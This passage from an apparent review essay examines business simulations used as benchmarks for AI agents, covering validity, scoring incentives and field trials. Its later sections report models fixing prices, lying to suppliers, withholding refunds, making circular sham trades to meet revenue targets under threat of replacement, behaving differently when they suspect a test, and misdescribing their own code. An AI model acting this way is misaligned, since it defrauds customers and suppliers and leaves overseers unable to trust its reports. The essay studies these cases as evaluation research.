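The rank correlation can be calculated from the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, where *n* is the number of models:

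ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 22) / (5 × 24) = −0.10

So the rankings show no agreement overall. Ranking these five models on CEO-Bench by average cash, with bankrupt runs counted as zero, gives the same order as ranking them by their best runs, so the use of best runs doesn't explain the lack of agreement. But without Claude Fable 5, the correlation among the other four is 0.8.

Neither figure is strong evidence. With five models, even a correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant on a two-sided test. Some of the ranks also mean very little. Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 all lost more than 90% of their money in CEO-Bench, and their order could easily change in another three runs. The same is true of their order in Vending-Bench 2, where they are less than $4,000 apart.

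Claude Fable 5 came last of the five in one test and first in the other, possibly because the tests reward different skills. Vending-Bench 2 depends heavily on bargaining by e-mail, which was a weakness of the later Fable 5.2. CEO-Bench depends more on analyzing data and writing programs, and its customers follow fixed rules. Chen and colleagues chose fixed rules partly because a supplier played by a language model can reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

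The settings differed too. Claude Fable 5's score in Vending-Bench 2 comes from its "High" setting, while CEO-Bench used each model's maximum reasoning effort. The two benchmarks also used different harnesses, which can change results a great deal. A proper comparison would run the same models, many more than five, with the same settings in both simulators.

YC-Bench adds little to the comparison because its results are for a different version of GLM. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly level with GLM-5 on YC-Bench and with the later GLM-5.2 on Vending-Bench 2.

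Noisy scores could also cause low agreement between benchmarks, as they could when students switched games. Vending-Bench 2 may have a reliability of 0.12 for places two to ten. If another benchmark had a reliability of 0.5, the two sets of scores for those models would correlate at only about 0.24 even if both benchmarks measured the same ability. Researchers therefore need to know each benchmark's reliability before concluding that two benchmarks measure different things.

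High agreement between two business benchmarks would be easier to find but just as easy to misread, because stronger models tend to be better at most tasks. Almost any two benchmarks will agree if the models tested range from very weak to very strong. Wolfe and Roberts faced a similar problem, since students who did well in the business game also tended to have good grades. A correlation between two business benchmarks would be evidence of business ability only if it remained among models of similar general ability.

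Even then, the shared ability might have little to do with business. All three benchmarks require an agent to keep useful notes and stick to a goal over hundreds or thousands of steps. Researchers could test this possibility by adding a long task with no buying or selling, such as maintaining a large computer program. If scores in the business simulations correlated no more strongly with each other than with scores on that task, the simulations would mainly be measuring how well an agent copes with long tasks. That is much of what Andon Labs set out to measure, but a high score would not show that the agent understands customers or prices.

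## Model checks: how closely a simulation must resemble a market

A simulator can produce stable rankings and still reward decisions that would fail in a real market, so researchers have to check the simulator as well as the players.

### Fidelity, verifiability and validity

*Fidelity, Verifiability, and Validity of Simulation* (Feinstein and Cannon, 2001) separates three properties that are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how realistic a simulation is for the person using it. Verification checks that the simulation works as its designer intended, mostly by finding errors in the program. A simulation is valid if the conclusions people draw from it also hold for the real system, and showing this requires evidence from outside the program.

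Three imaginary versions of the lamp game show how a simulation can have one of these properties without the others:

- **Fidelity only.** The game has photographs of the shop, e-mails from customers and a full set of accounts. Because of a programming mistake, refunds increase the company's cash, so a team can get rich by selling broken lamps.
- **Verification only.** The program is a bare spreadsheet with no mistakes in it, but its designer assumed that a higher price always attracts more customers. Players who learn this lesson will lose money in a real shop.
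- **Validity without fidelity.** The game is a single box in which the player types a price. The demand formula comes from a real shop's sales records, so the best price in the game is close to the best price in the shop.

Feinstein and Cannon warn that a game like the second one could be "externally disastrous" even though players understand it perfectly. They also point out that validity depends on a game's purpose. If teachers use it to assess students, doing well in it has to require real business skills. An accurate model doesn't guarantee that, because it may be so complex that players never work out how their decisions affect sales, and their scores will then partly reflect guesswork.

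### The dispute over PIMS

The most sustained attempt to check business games against real data used PIMS (Profit Impact of Marketing Strategies), a database that grew out of planning models at General Electric. Companies reported figures for each of their business units, and researchers looked for patterns in profitability. Anthony Faria and several colleagues proposed that a valid marketing game should reproduce those patterns. John Dickinson, who had worked with Faria on the random-strategy test, rejected the idea in three papers. Both have written marketing games, so neither was a neutral judge.

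Green and Faria ran the first test. Sidney Schoeffler, a founder of PIMS, had reported that "the laws of the marketplace" explain up to 80% of the differences in business performance. Green and Faria took this to mean that a good strategy should keep working when the competitors change. They took the winner's decisions from each of 25 industries in the game Compete, put them in place of the winner's decisions in another industry, and reran the game. Eighteen of the 25 transferred companies won again and three came second. Derrick Neal later made 12 such transfers in the game Markstrat2, and all 12 companies finished first or second.

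Dickinson (2003) shows in *A Misuse of PIMS for the Validation of Marketing Management Simulation Games* that this misreads Schoeffler, whose "marketplace" includes competitors. Several of the variables behind the 80% figure, such as price and product quality, are measured relative to competitors. The test was also too easy, because each transferred company replaced the local winner and so faced only companies which that winner had already beaten.

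Dickinson demonstrated the problem with 48 MBA students in ten industries of his own game, making every possible transfer between industries:

| Result of 90 transfers | Newcomer replaces the winner | Newcomer replaces the last-placed company |
|---|---|---|
| Finished first | 26 | 1 |
| Finished second | 24 | 7 |

In the second version, 56 of the 90 newcomers finished last, which tougher opposition alone cannot explain. Competitors must have affected each other's earnings in this game, as they do in real markets. If they had not, a newcomer that finished last in the second version would have earned the same amount in the first. That was less than all the companies that had originally placed between first and last earned, and it would have faced those same companies in the first version, so it would have come third at best. At most 34 newcomers could then have finished first or second in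 the first version, but 50 did.

Much of the effect also did not show up in the rankings. Even when the newcomer replaced the winner, it earned less than it had in its original industry in 89 of the 90 transfers. Part of the loss comes from the method, because the transferred companies repeated their old decisions and could not respond to their new rivals. Neal wondered whether such experiments test strategies or just replay decisions out of context.

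In the second test, Faria and Wellington checked whether companies with larger market shares earned more, as PIMS had found. They predicted correlations above 0.5. Dickinson (2006) points out in *The Invalidity of Profit=f(Market Share) PIMS Validation of Marketing Games* that seven of the eight correlations were below that. Faria and Wellington reported all eight as statistically significant, but this only showed that the correlations were above zero.

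The 0.5 threshold had no clear basis in PIMS. The PIMS result comes from a model with 37 variables, and the strength of that result varies between industries. Large companies may earn more partly because producing in bulk lowers their costs. A game for beginners may reasonably leave out this effect, which would make its companies less likely to show the pattern.

The third test, by Wellington and Faria, examined how companies divide up a market. Robert Buzzell, an early PIMS researcher, had found that each company's market share averaged 0.64 times that of the next larger company. In the marketing game Merlin, the ratio was about 0.9, which makes for a much more even market. With four companies, a ratio of 0.64 gives shares of about 43%, 28%, 18% and 11%, while a ratio of 0.9 gives 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%.

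Wellington and Faria considered the steady ratio consistent with PIMS. But Dickinson (2010) reports in *The Invalidity of "Natural Market Structure" PIMS Validation of Simulation Game* that only 1.6% of the 1,218 business units in Buzzell's analysis had a ratio above 0.9. The formula that Wellington and Faria labeled the PIMS model was also not the one Buzzell used. And their industries had six to 12 companies, while PIMS recorded the market shares of at most four.

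A ratio that is very rare in real markets is a sign that the companies in the game are unusually alike, perhaps because student companies often start out identical and compete for only a few periods. Dickinson therefore goes too far in calling the comparison meaningless on the grounds that real ratios cover the whole range from zero to one and any ratio would match some real market.

Overall, Dickinson's argument is stronger. The first test relied on a misreading, the second failed by its own standard and the third used the wrong formula. These comparisons therefore do not show that the games are realistic. This is not evidence that the games are unrealistic, and Dickinson himself says that his 2003 results give no reason to doubt Compete or Markstrat2.

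Even a close match with PIMS would have been weak evidence, since very different models can produce the same averages. Norris describes a stricter check called event validity, in which researchers compare a model's predictions with the recorded history of the system it represents. For a business game, this would mean entering a real company's past decisions and seeing whether the game predicts the company's actual results.

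### Whether added realism helps

Designers can make a game more realistic by adding products, regions or a stock market, but Norris explains that each addition makes it harder for players to see which decision caused which result. He also distinguishes realism from verisimilitude, which is how real a game feels to its players. The two can conflict, because a designer may have to exaggerate or simplify part of a market to make the whole feel real, much as a playwright does with dialogue.

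Much of the research on realism and complexity is about teaching. Joseph Wolfe ran an experiment in 1978 on what students learned from business games at three levels of complexity. Feinstein and Cannon review studies of training, mainly from the 1960s and 1970s, and report that higher fidelity did not make training more effective. Some studies found that people learned more from simpler simulations, and one found that very realistic simulations overwhelmed beginners. This research doesn't settle whether realism makes scores more meaningful, because a game that teaches well may still rank players badly.

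The evidence on scores is limited. The two career follow-ups that used game results cannot settle the question. The one with the more complex game found a link to salary, but its students also played alone, which could explain the link instead. The Tailorshop predicted success at work only slightly better, if at all, than much simpler tests.

Norris also describes a study suggesting that scores can be meaningful without a match to market data. Wolfe had middle managers play a business game in teams of three, grouping people whose salaries and promotions had followed similar paths over the previous ten years. The correlation between a team's career record and its economic performance in the game was 0.75, far higher than in any of the follow-ups of students. Grouping similar people would have raised the correlation by averaging out some individual luck. Norris does not give the number of teams.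 If there were ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9.

### Guessing at a hidden demand curve

A small example shows why Goosen thinks hidden demand formulas leave players guessing. Suppose a company makes lamps for $10 each, charges $18 and sells 12,000 of them. Its managers want to know whether to change the price. Two simple demand curves fit what they have seen so far, where *P* is the price in dollars:

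- Curve A: lamps sold = 30,000 − 1,000*P*
- Curve B: lamps sold = 48,000 − 2,000*P*

| Price | Lamps sold, curve A | Profit, curve A | Lamps sold, curve B | Profit, curve B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 13,000 | $91,000 | 14,000 | $98,000 |
| $18 | 12,000 | $96,000 | 12,000 | $96,000 |
| $20 | 10,000 | $100,000 | 8,000 | $80,000 |

The best price is $20 on curve A and $17 on curve B. The managers cannot work out from only one quarter's results whether to raise or lower the price.

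They could try $19 for a quarter to find out which curve is right. If the market stays the same size, they will sell 11,000 lamps on curve A and 10,000 on curve B. But if the true curve is B and the whole market grows by 10% that quarter, they will also sell 11,000. They will conclude that the curve is A, raise the price to $20 and earn $88,000 a quarter in the larger market, when they could have earned $107,800 at $17.

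Goosen supports his objection by quoting Wellington and Faria's 2001 finding that players did not fully understand their market even in a very simple game with software to help them.

However, real managers can't see their demand curves either, so working them out from sales is part of the skill a test should measure. Goosen's criticism applies most strongly when players have too few chances to experiment. A student team with eight rounds and dozens of decisions cannot test each one separately. An AI agent that runs a shop for 365 simulated days can change one price at a time, go back to the old price and compare many days of sales. If it still can't find a good price, the hidden formulas are a much less convincing explanation for its failure.

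### Suppliers that follow rules

Unlike older business games, AI benchmarks can simulate conversations in addition to demand. In Vending-Bench 2, language models play the suppliers. Andon Labs based the benchmark's dishonest suppliers and late deliveries on its experience with real vending machines.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with using a language model as a supplier. The model may quote different prices each time, even if the agent behaves the same way. An eloquent agent may also be able to talk it into selling at a loss. A high score would then show that the agent is good at manipulating language models, which may not help it with human suppliers.

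Their benchmark, developed mainly at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has agents run up to four online stores for a simulated year. It separates a supplier's decisions from its words:

1. The agent sends a message containing an offer.
2. Fixed rules determine whether the supplier accepts, makes a counteroffer or walks away.
3. A language model writes the supplier's reply, which has to state that decision and the exact price.
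4. Before recording a sale, the program checks that the price matches the one set by the rules.

In one example, a supplier called Ridge Express asks ¥149.81 for a product that the agent can resell for about ¥200. The supplier's hidden minimum is ¥101.27, and nothing the agent writes can bring the price below that. The rules also make a supplier firmer if the agent concedes quickly, as often happens when people bargain.

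Rules are easier to verify than a language model, because anyone can check whether the program follows them. They also reduce random variation. Suppose an agent's own inconsistency gives its final balance a standard deviation of $2,000, and unpredictable suppliers independently add another $2,000. The total is about $2,800 (the square root of 2,000² + 2,000²), and evaluators need twice as many runs to measure the average equally well. More runs can make up for this added variation, but they won't help if suppliers are too easy to persuade, because that inflates the score in every run.

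Rules make a simulation less realistic, though. A real supplier might lower a price because a buyer convincingly promises steady orders. In E-Commerce Bench, the bargaining rules take account of the agent's offers but not its arguments, so this kind of persuasion has no effect.

Fan and colleagues go too far in attributing differences in outcome entirely to the agents' decisions and not to chance, because agents behave differently from run to run. The wording of suppliers' messages also varies, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this affects how well agents spot fraud, since the clues to some scams are in the text. All runs share one random seed for sales, which limits the results to one simulated market, as in CEO-Bench.

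Real data does not guarantee a valid model either. The products and demand settings in E-Commerce Bench are based on Alibaba's shopping platforms. Yet in some product categories, pricing below the public reference price reduces demand just as much as pricing the same amount above it. Real customers sometimes distrust a bargain, but the designers assumed this exact symmetry. An agent that expects lower prices to attract buyers would lose money in those categories, though the same expectation might be right for a real shop.

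Improving the simulated suppliers also doesn't address the main difference between the simulation and a real shop. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says that this difference was human customers, who could talk to the agent and "created all of these strange scenarios".

### When an agent suspects a simulation

A simulation's realism matters more for AI agents than it did for students. Students may take more risks in a game than they would with real money, but they all know that it is a game. AI agents differ in how often they suspect that they are in a simulation, so their suspicions can change their ranking as well as their scores.

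Vending-Bench 2 gives agents some reason to suspect that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs' instructions tell the agent that it works for a company called Vendings and Stuff and that its performance will be evaluated after a year. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark, as described earlier, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 may also have suspected something. According to the website Claude World, it wrote about "in-game time" when planning and called the end-of-year notice "the simulation".

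Such suspicions can affect how an agent treats people. In a 2026 talk, Petersson described a run in which Claude Fable 5 considered not paying a refund for a defective product because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

This has two possible explanations. The model may have believed that nobody would be harmed, in which case it might well pay a real customer. Or it may have been looking for an excuse to keep the money, and would have found a different one in a real shop. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) somewhat supports the second explanation, reporting that AI models find ways to rationalize misconduct. To tell the two apart, evaluators could give the model the same refund request many times, with and without signs that the customer is simulated.

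Petersson also cites results from Anthropic showing that models behave differently when they are more aware of being in a simulation. But the measure of awareness is based on what models say, so a model that suspects a test without mentioning it would count as unaware. A model might also behave better if it thinks someone is checking, so evaluators can't assume that suspicion makes behavior worse.

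### Digital clones

Andon Labs is trying to reduce this suspicion by starting its simulations from real businesses. An agent first runs a real shop, café or radio station and builds up a history of messages and decisions. At a chosen moment, Andon Labs copies that history and the state of the business into a simulation. Evaluators can run the simulation from that point as often as they like, with different models. Petersson calls the copies digital clones and says it is "absolutely impossible" for the model to know in the first few turns that it is in a simulation.

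The first published example comes from a radio station run by Google's Gemini. A listener asked for "Erika", a marching song closely associated with the Nazi-era German army, and Gemini played it. One incident cannot show how often a model would do this, so Andon Labs cloned the station and replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

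The 25 trials clearly separate Grok from the two models that refused, but they give only rough estimates of each model's true rate. Gemini's could be from about 30% to 70%, and a model that refused all 25 times might still play the song in up to 11% of cases. The other models also seem to have inherited a history created by Gemini, which may have influenced their choices.

There is little public evidence on whether agents suspect that the cloned shops are simulations. During the talk, Petersson asked an agent in a newly cloned shop whether it thought it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running "a very real store". But this is a single answer, and a model's statement about itself does not prove what it has inferred.

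Clones are better suited to studying single decisions than a year of trading. The real history makes the first decision convincing, but the simulator generates every later customer and supplier. After a few simulated months, most of the agent's recent experience comes from the simulator, and its profit depends on the same uncertain assumptions about demand as it does in any other benchmark.

But clones could make those assumptions easier to test. Andon Labs could copy a shop as it was three months ago, enter the shop's actual prices and stock since then, and compare the simulated sales with the real ones. This is the check of event validity that Norris described. A simulator that failed it would be a poor basis for predicting an agent's profits in that shop.

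## Observed behaviour: how students and AI agents exploit the score

An error-free simulator can still encourage bad management, because players care about the number that decides their grade or ranking. Teach complained in 1987 that some teams cut all their research spending or ordered no raw materials in the last round of a business game, since the benefits would only have arrived after the game was over. Others charged an extremely high price and hoped to sell at least a few units. Some teams led until the end and then lost first place to a competitor that used such tricks. This was one reason he wanted to grade forecasts instead of profits. Teach gives no figures for how often this happened, but AI agents now behave similarly in simulations that record every decision.

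### End-play

End-play means moves near a known final round that raise the score but would harm the firm if the firm kept operating. Suppose a lamp company enters the final quarter with $200,000 in cash and 10,000 lamps in stock. Its score is the cash it holds at the end. It sells the lamps for $20 each. In a normal quarter it also spends $40,000 on advertising, $30,000 on research and $100,000 on making 10,000 lamps to sell the next quarter. A team that uses end-play skips the research and the production.

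Another year of normal operation under new managers would show what each team left behind. The end-play company could sell only 9,000 lamps a quarter, because the missed research would make its lamps look dated.

| | Normal final quarter | End-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Lamp sales | +$200,000 | +$200,000 |
| Advertising | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Research | −$30,000 | $0 |
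| Lamps for next quarter | −$100,000 | $0 |
| **Final score** | **$230,000** | **$360,000** |
| Cash a year later | $350,000 | $300,000 |
| Stock a year later, at cost | $100,000 | $90,000 |

The end-play team scores 57% more, but a year later its company is worth $60,000 less. Most of the damage comes from the first quarter after the game, when the new managers have nothing to sell. (They save that quarter's advertising budget, but this doesn't make up for the lost sales.)

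The scoring rule determines which shortcuts raise the score. If the score were the final quarter's profit, skipping production would gain nothing, because unsold lamps would count as an asset, but cutting research would still raise profit from $30,000 to $60,000. Vending-Bench 2 counts only cash, so skipping the last orders raises the score there too.

### Gambling for first place

Ranking players against each other creates a different problem. Suppose a team is $50,000 behind the leader and more than $100,000 ahead of third place with one quarter to go. If everyone plays normally, each team earns $40,000 and the second-place team stays second. It could instead set a risky price with a 20% chance of earning $150,000 and an 80% chance of losing $30,000.

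| | Normal plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | $40,000 | $6,000 |
| Chance of finishing first | 0% | 20% |
| Chance of finishing second | 100% | 80% |

The gamble loses the company $34,000 on average but can't hurt the team's ranking, because the team will finish second at worst. The leader has an incentive to avoid risk, even when a risky plan would earn more on average. Two equally good managers could therefore make very different decisions in the same round just because one of them is ahead.

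Some students plan for this. Interviewers questioned 11 teams during a semester of DECIDE, the economics game that Markulis had used with business professionals. One team, in fourth place of five, hoped to reach the top by making a drastic change near the end, but did not yet know what change. Another planned to stay close to the leader and then make a big price move at the last moment. The instructor had not told the teams which round would be the last, which made both plans harder to carry out.

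Benchmarks can reward the same behavior. CEO-Bench ranks models by the best of three runs, and the gamble above has a 49% chance of paying off at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.8³). An agent trying only to maximize its cash has no reason to take the gamble, but a developer who picks the agent with the best single run will tend to pick one that takes it.

### Follow-the-leader

Trailing teams can also copy whoever is winning. In seven classes that played DECIDE between 2008 and 2011, trailing teams made 72 pricing decisions in the second and third rounds. In 51% of them, the team moved its price toward the one the leader had just charged, and in another 8% it moved toward the leader's price and overshot it. Teams left the price alone in 24% of cases and moved away from the leader in 17%. Promotion budgets followed the leader's in 53% of second-round decisions. (The published figures for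 one class seem to repeat another's by mistake, but leaving out the repeated ones only changes 51% to 50%.)

Counting only the decisions in which a team changed its price is more informative, and 78% of those changes were in the leader's direction. Random changes would move toward the leader about half the time, so 78% is well above chance, but it doesn't prove that teams were copying. A team that charges too much may cut its price because of its own poor sales and end up closer to the leader without having looked at the leader's price.

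The 11 interviewed teams came from two later classes. Most had bought information about their competitors but said they had not copied the leader. One team had tried copying because nothing else was working. Another thought the top teams might just be lucky, and a third looked at the figures but wasn't sure how to use them. In the second and third rounds, only one of ten price decisions in the first class moved toward the leader's price, compared with four of eight in the second class.

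In the first class, copying the team that led after the first round would have been a bad idea, because that team finished last. The eventual winner started in last place and considered copying, but stuck to slow, steady growth.

Students in four classes played another game, in markets of 13 to 19 companies, and 52% of their price decisions moved toward the leader's price, not far below the 60% in the seven earlier classes. The 52% includes 29% that overshot the leader's price, largely because most companies in two of the four classes cut their prices in the same round. Leaving out the decisions that overshot gives 23%, which makes these students seem to copy less.

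Copying is not really exploitation, because it is legal, real companies watch each other's prices closely, and, unlike end-play, it does not sacrifice the company's future. But it makes the score harder to interpret, as any ready-made strategy does.

Copying a single decision can also backfire. If Team C had copied the winner's $25 price in the lamp game from the first section, its profit would have fallen from $37,100 to $32,100, because it had made only 7,000 lamps and could not have served the extra customers the lower price attracted. To copy successfully, a team has to understand which of the leader's decisions depend on each other.

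### Deception and price-fixing in Vending-Bench

Andon Labs' published instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell each agent that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that agents were also told to do "whatever it takes" to maximize that balance.

Claude Opus 4.6 took this literally in February 2026. The business magazine Inc. quotes Andon Labs' list of the model's misconduct, which includes fixing prices, deceiving competitors, exploiting a desperate one, and lying to suppliers about exclusivity. The model also offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. Claude World adds that it recruited three rivals into a price cartel.

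In July, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run neighboring vending machines in the Arena, the competitive version of the test. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) retells TechCrunch's report in Ukrainian. All three models paid $1.50 a bottle for their drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude's water sales fell to zero overnight. Claude accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it. When Claude matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management sent the same noncommittal reply to every complaint and never intervened.

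These agreements failed because a machine could earn more by undercutting the others. If three machines share 90 sales a day equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of $19.50. A machine that charges $2.14 and takes all 90 sales makes $57.60.

Claude went on to break 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

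Even so, Claude did not win the Arena. The Japanese site TechFeed reports results of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Claude's record of $11,182 comes from its solo runs, where it had no rivals to make deals with, yet Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* attributes the record to lying and breaking deals.

Agents can lie to suppliers in solo runs too, and doing so can increase their profit. In September, Andon Labs described a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price. On a soda that sells for $2.50, this would raise the profit from $1.15 to $1.50. In another run, Claude multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices.

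Andon Labs uses a strict definition of lying, which makes these reports more convincing. Models often misremember prices, so the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working memory at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made up the number on purpose.

Newer models behave better than older ones in some ways and worse in others. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

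### Whether misconduct explains high scores

In *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, Novak (2026) presents the results as a choice between honesty and profit. Claude Opus 4.8 performed worse than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had removed training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Andon Labs thinks this training encouraged dishonest dealing and made the model better at earning money.

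The comparison is not clean, though, because any of several differences could have lowered Opus 4.8's earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model still fixed prices, but less often, and that it also did badly on a test of spatial reasoning, where lying to suppliers would not help. At its highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens (units of text produced while thinking) as Opus 4.7. This filled its working memory faster, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often.

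Misconduct isn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, yet its average solo score was more than $4,000 higher than Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.5 joined price cartels, but it paid every refund and still made more money in the Arena than Claude Opus 4.7, which refused hundreds of refund requests. Dishonesty probably raises a given model's score somewhat, but differences in skill between models matter more.

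### CoffeeBench's accounting test

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents under pressure also inflate their accounts. Its simulation has two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by a separate AI agent. In the main test, the agents tried to maximize net income over 90 simulated days. None of the roasters under evaluation traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message.

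For the pressure test, both roasters had 30 days to reach $20,000 in revenue, more than any model had managed without a target. Their instructions said that they would lose the job if they missed this target and that nothing else mattered. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and the researchers varied the model that ran the other.

GPT-6 Astra found a way to reach the target without winning more customers. In one run, the two roasters made what auditors call a circular trade. Each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price, with 90 days to pay, and each recorded $30,000 in revenue.

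In a second version, the target was $8,000 in net income. Two Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. The coffee had cost them about $7 a kilogram. Under ordinary accounting rules, a sale counts as revenue on delivery, but a purchase becomes a cost only when the company sells or uses the goods. Each roaster therefore recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and held a kilogram of coffee valued at $12,000 on its books. One of them then turned away orders from real customers, because roasting more coffee would have used up the expensive kilogram.

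A third version revalued unsold stock at market prices when the run ended, which removed most of the gain. The table shows how many runs included a circular trade at an inflated price.

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Net income target | Net income target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
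| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same targets and refused every proposal, saying the revenue would have "no real economic substance". There were only three runs per version, but the difference between Claude accepting 0 of 9 proposals and GPT-6 Astra accepting 7 of 9 is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002). Claude's nine refusals are still consistent with an acceptance rate of up to 28%.

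GPT-6 Astra ran one of the roasters in every run, so these rates show which models will go along with a scheme but not which would start one with a different partner. Astra is also the model that never lied in Vending-Bench, so good conduct in one simulation doesn't guarantee good conduct in another.

The experiment does not quite show that pressure causes the misconduct, because the revenue version changed the score as well as adding the threat of replacement. Sugiura and colleagues contrast this version with the main test, where no agent cheated, but the main test scored agents on net income and revalued the stock, so circular trades would have gained them very little. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking agents to maximize revenue without threatening to replace them.

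Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the trades. Two Astra agents with the revenue target made such trades in all three runs without the sentence, and in none when it warned of an external audit or said the trades were fraud. Average revenue fell from about $34,500 to about $17,300, below the target. The agents still tried to raise revenue by selling coffee below cost, and a profit of $187 became a loss of between $2,000 and $3,900.

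### Flaws, bad goals and broken norms

Some of these tricks work only because of a flaw in the simulator. Charging an extremely high price is profitable only if the demand formula leaves a few buyers at any price. The $12,000 kilogram of coffee raised net income only because the simulated accounts did not write it down to a realistic value. Profit made this way is no evidence that an agent could make money anywhere else, and the designer should fix the program.

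End-play comes from a badly chosen goal. A team that stops production in the last round understands the scoring rule, as did the agents that sold coffee at a loss to raise revenue. Their scores may be good evidence of ability, but they are a poor predictor of how the same players would run a company for an owner who wanted it to survive.

Fixing prices, inventing quotes and withholding refunds break norms that a real firm must obey. They could work outside the simulator, at least until someone complained to a bank, a court or a regulator. In Vending-Bench Arena, complaints to management had no effect, so an agent had little reason to expect consequences.

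One action can have more than one of these causes. The revenue swap would count as fraud at a real firm, but the agents' instructions also told them to ignore everything except revenue.

How much broken norms should count against a score depends on who is using it. A shop owner should discount profits that came from lies and unpaid refunds, because the owner would be liable for them. A safety evaluator testing whether an agent could support itself should count those profits in full, since an agent outside its operators' control might not obey the law. An honest agent's score could even understate its ability to support itself if the agent would behave differently under other instructions.

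### Whether the agents are only playing a game

Bluffing in poker isn't fraud, because all the players have agreed to it. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation might see a false quote to a simulated supplier the same way. TechFeed notes that, days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. An agent treating the simulation as a game would also explain how Anthropic could report this. Petersson replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably.

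If the agents are only playing, they should lie less when they believe the supplier is real. The property to measure is how consistently a model behaves whether or not it thinks it is in a test, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls evaluation invariance.

A small experiment outside business shows how this might work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Some runs began with an extra line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

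Fable 5.2 behaved better when it knew that the task was a test, which seems to contradict the game explanation. But the extra line also implied that someone was checking its behavior. Evaluators could separate these effects by independently varying whether the agent believes that its suppliers are real people and whether it believes that anyone will read its e-mails. An agent that lies only because it thinks it is playing a game should lie less to suppliers it believes are real, even when it expects nobody to check, while an agent that is afraid of getting caught should lie less whenever it expects someone to check.

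In CoffeeBench, telling agents that circular trades are fraud worked as well as warning them of an audit, even though the statement did not mention any checks. The agents may have assumed, as players of a game often do, that anything the rules didn't forbid was allowed. That assumption would be dangerous in a real firm, because no employer can list every kind of fraud in advance.

These tests work only if the agent believes what it is told. Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper, and 新智元 points out that some of its suspicions were correct, since the published description mentions dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. Anthropic's audit of the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice. As cheema notes, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made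 the model's behaviour better or worse.

Fewer recorded lies could also mean that a model is better at hiding its lies. When an automated grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader, because the model's explanations sounded honest. Closer inspection showed that the model's code used different numbers from the ones it had described.

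## Field trials: AI agents running real businesses

In a field trial, an AI agent runs a business with real money and real customers. The agent's profits can't be inflated by a flaw in a simulator, and customers may not want what it sells. There have been only a few such trials, and the agents lost money in most of them.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most recent trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, in which AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. On November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each opened five businesses, with $1,000 of capital per business. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that every business had a US bank account, a debit card, online payments, web hosting, a browser and e-mail, and that the agents could start more agents to share the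 work.

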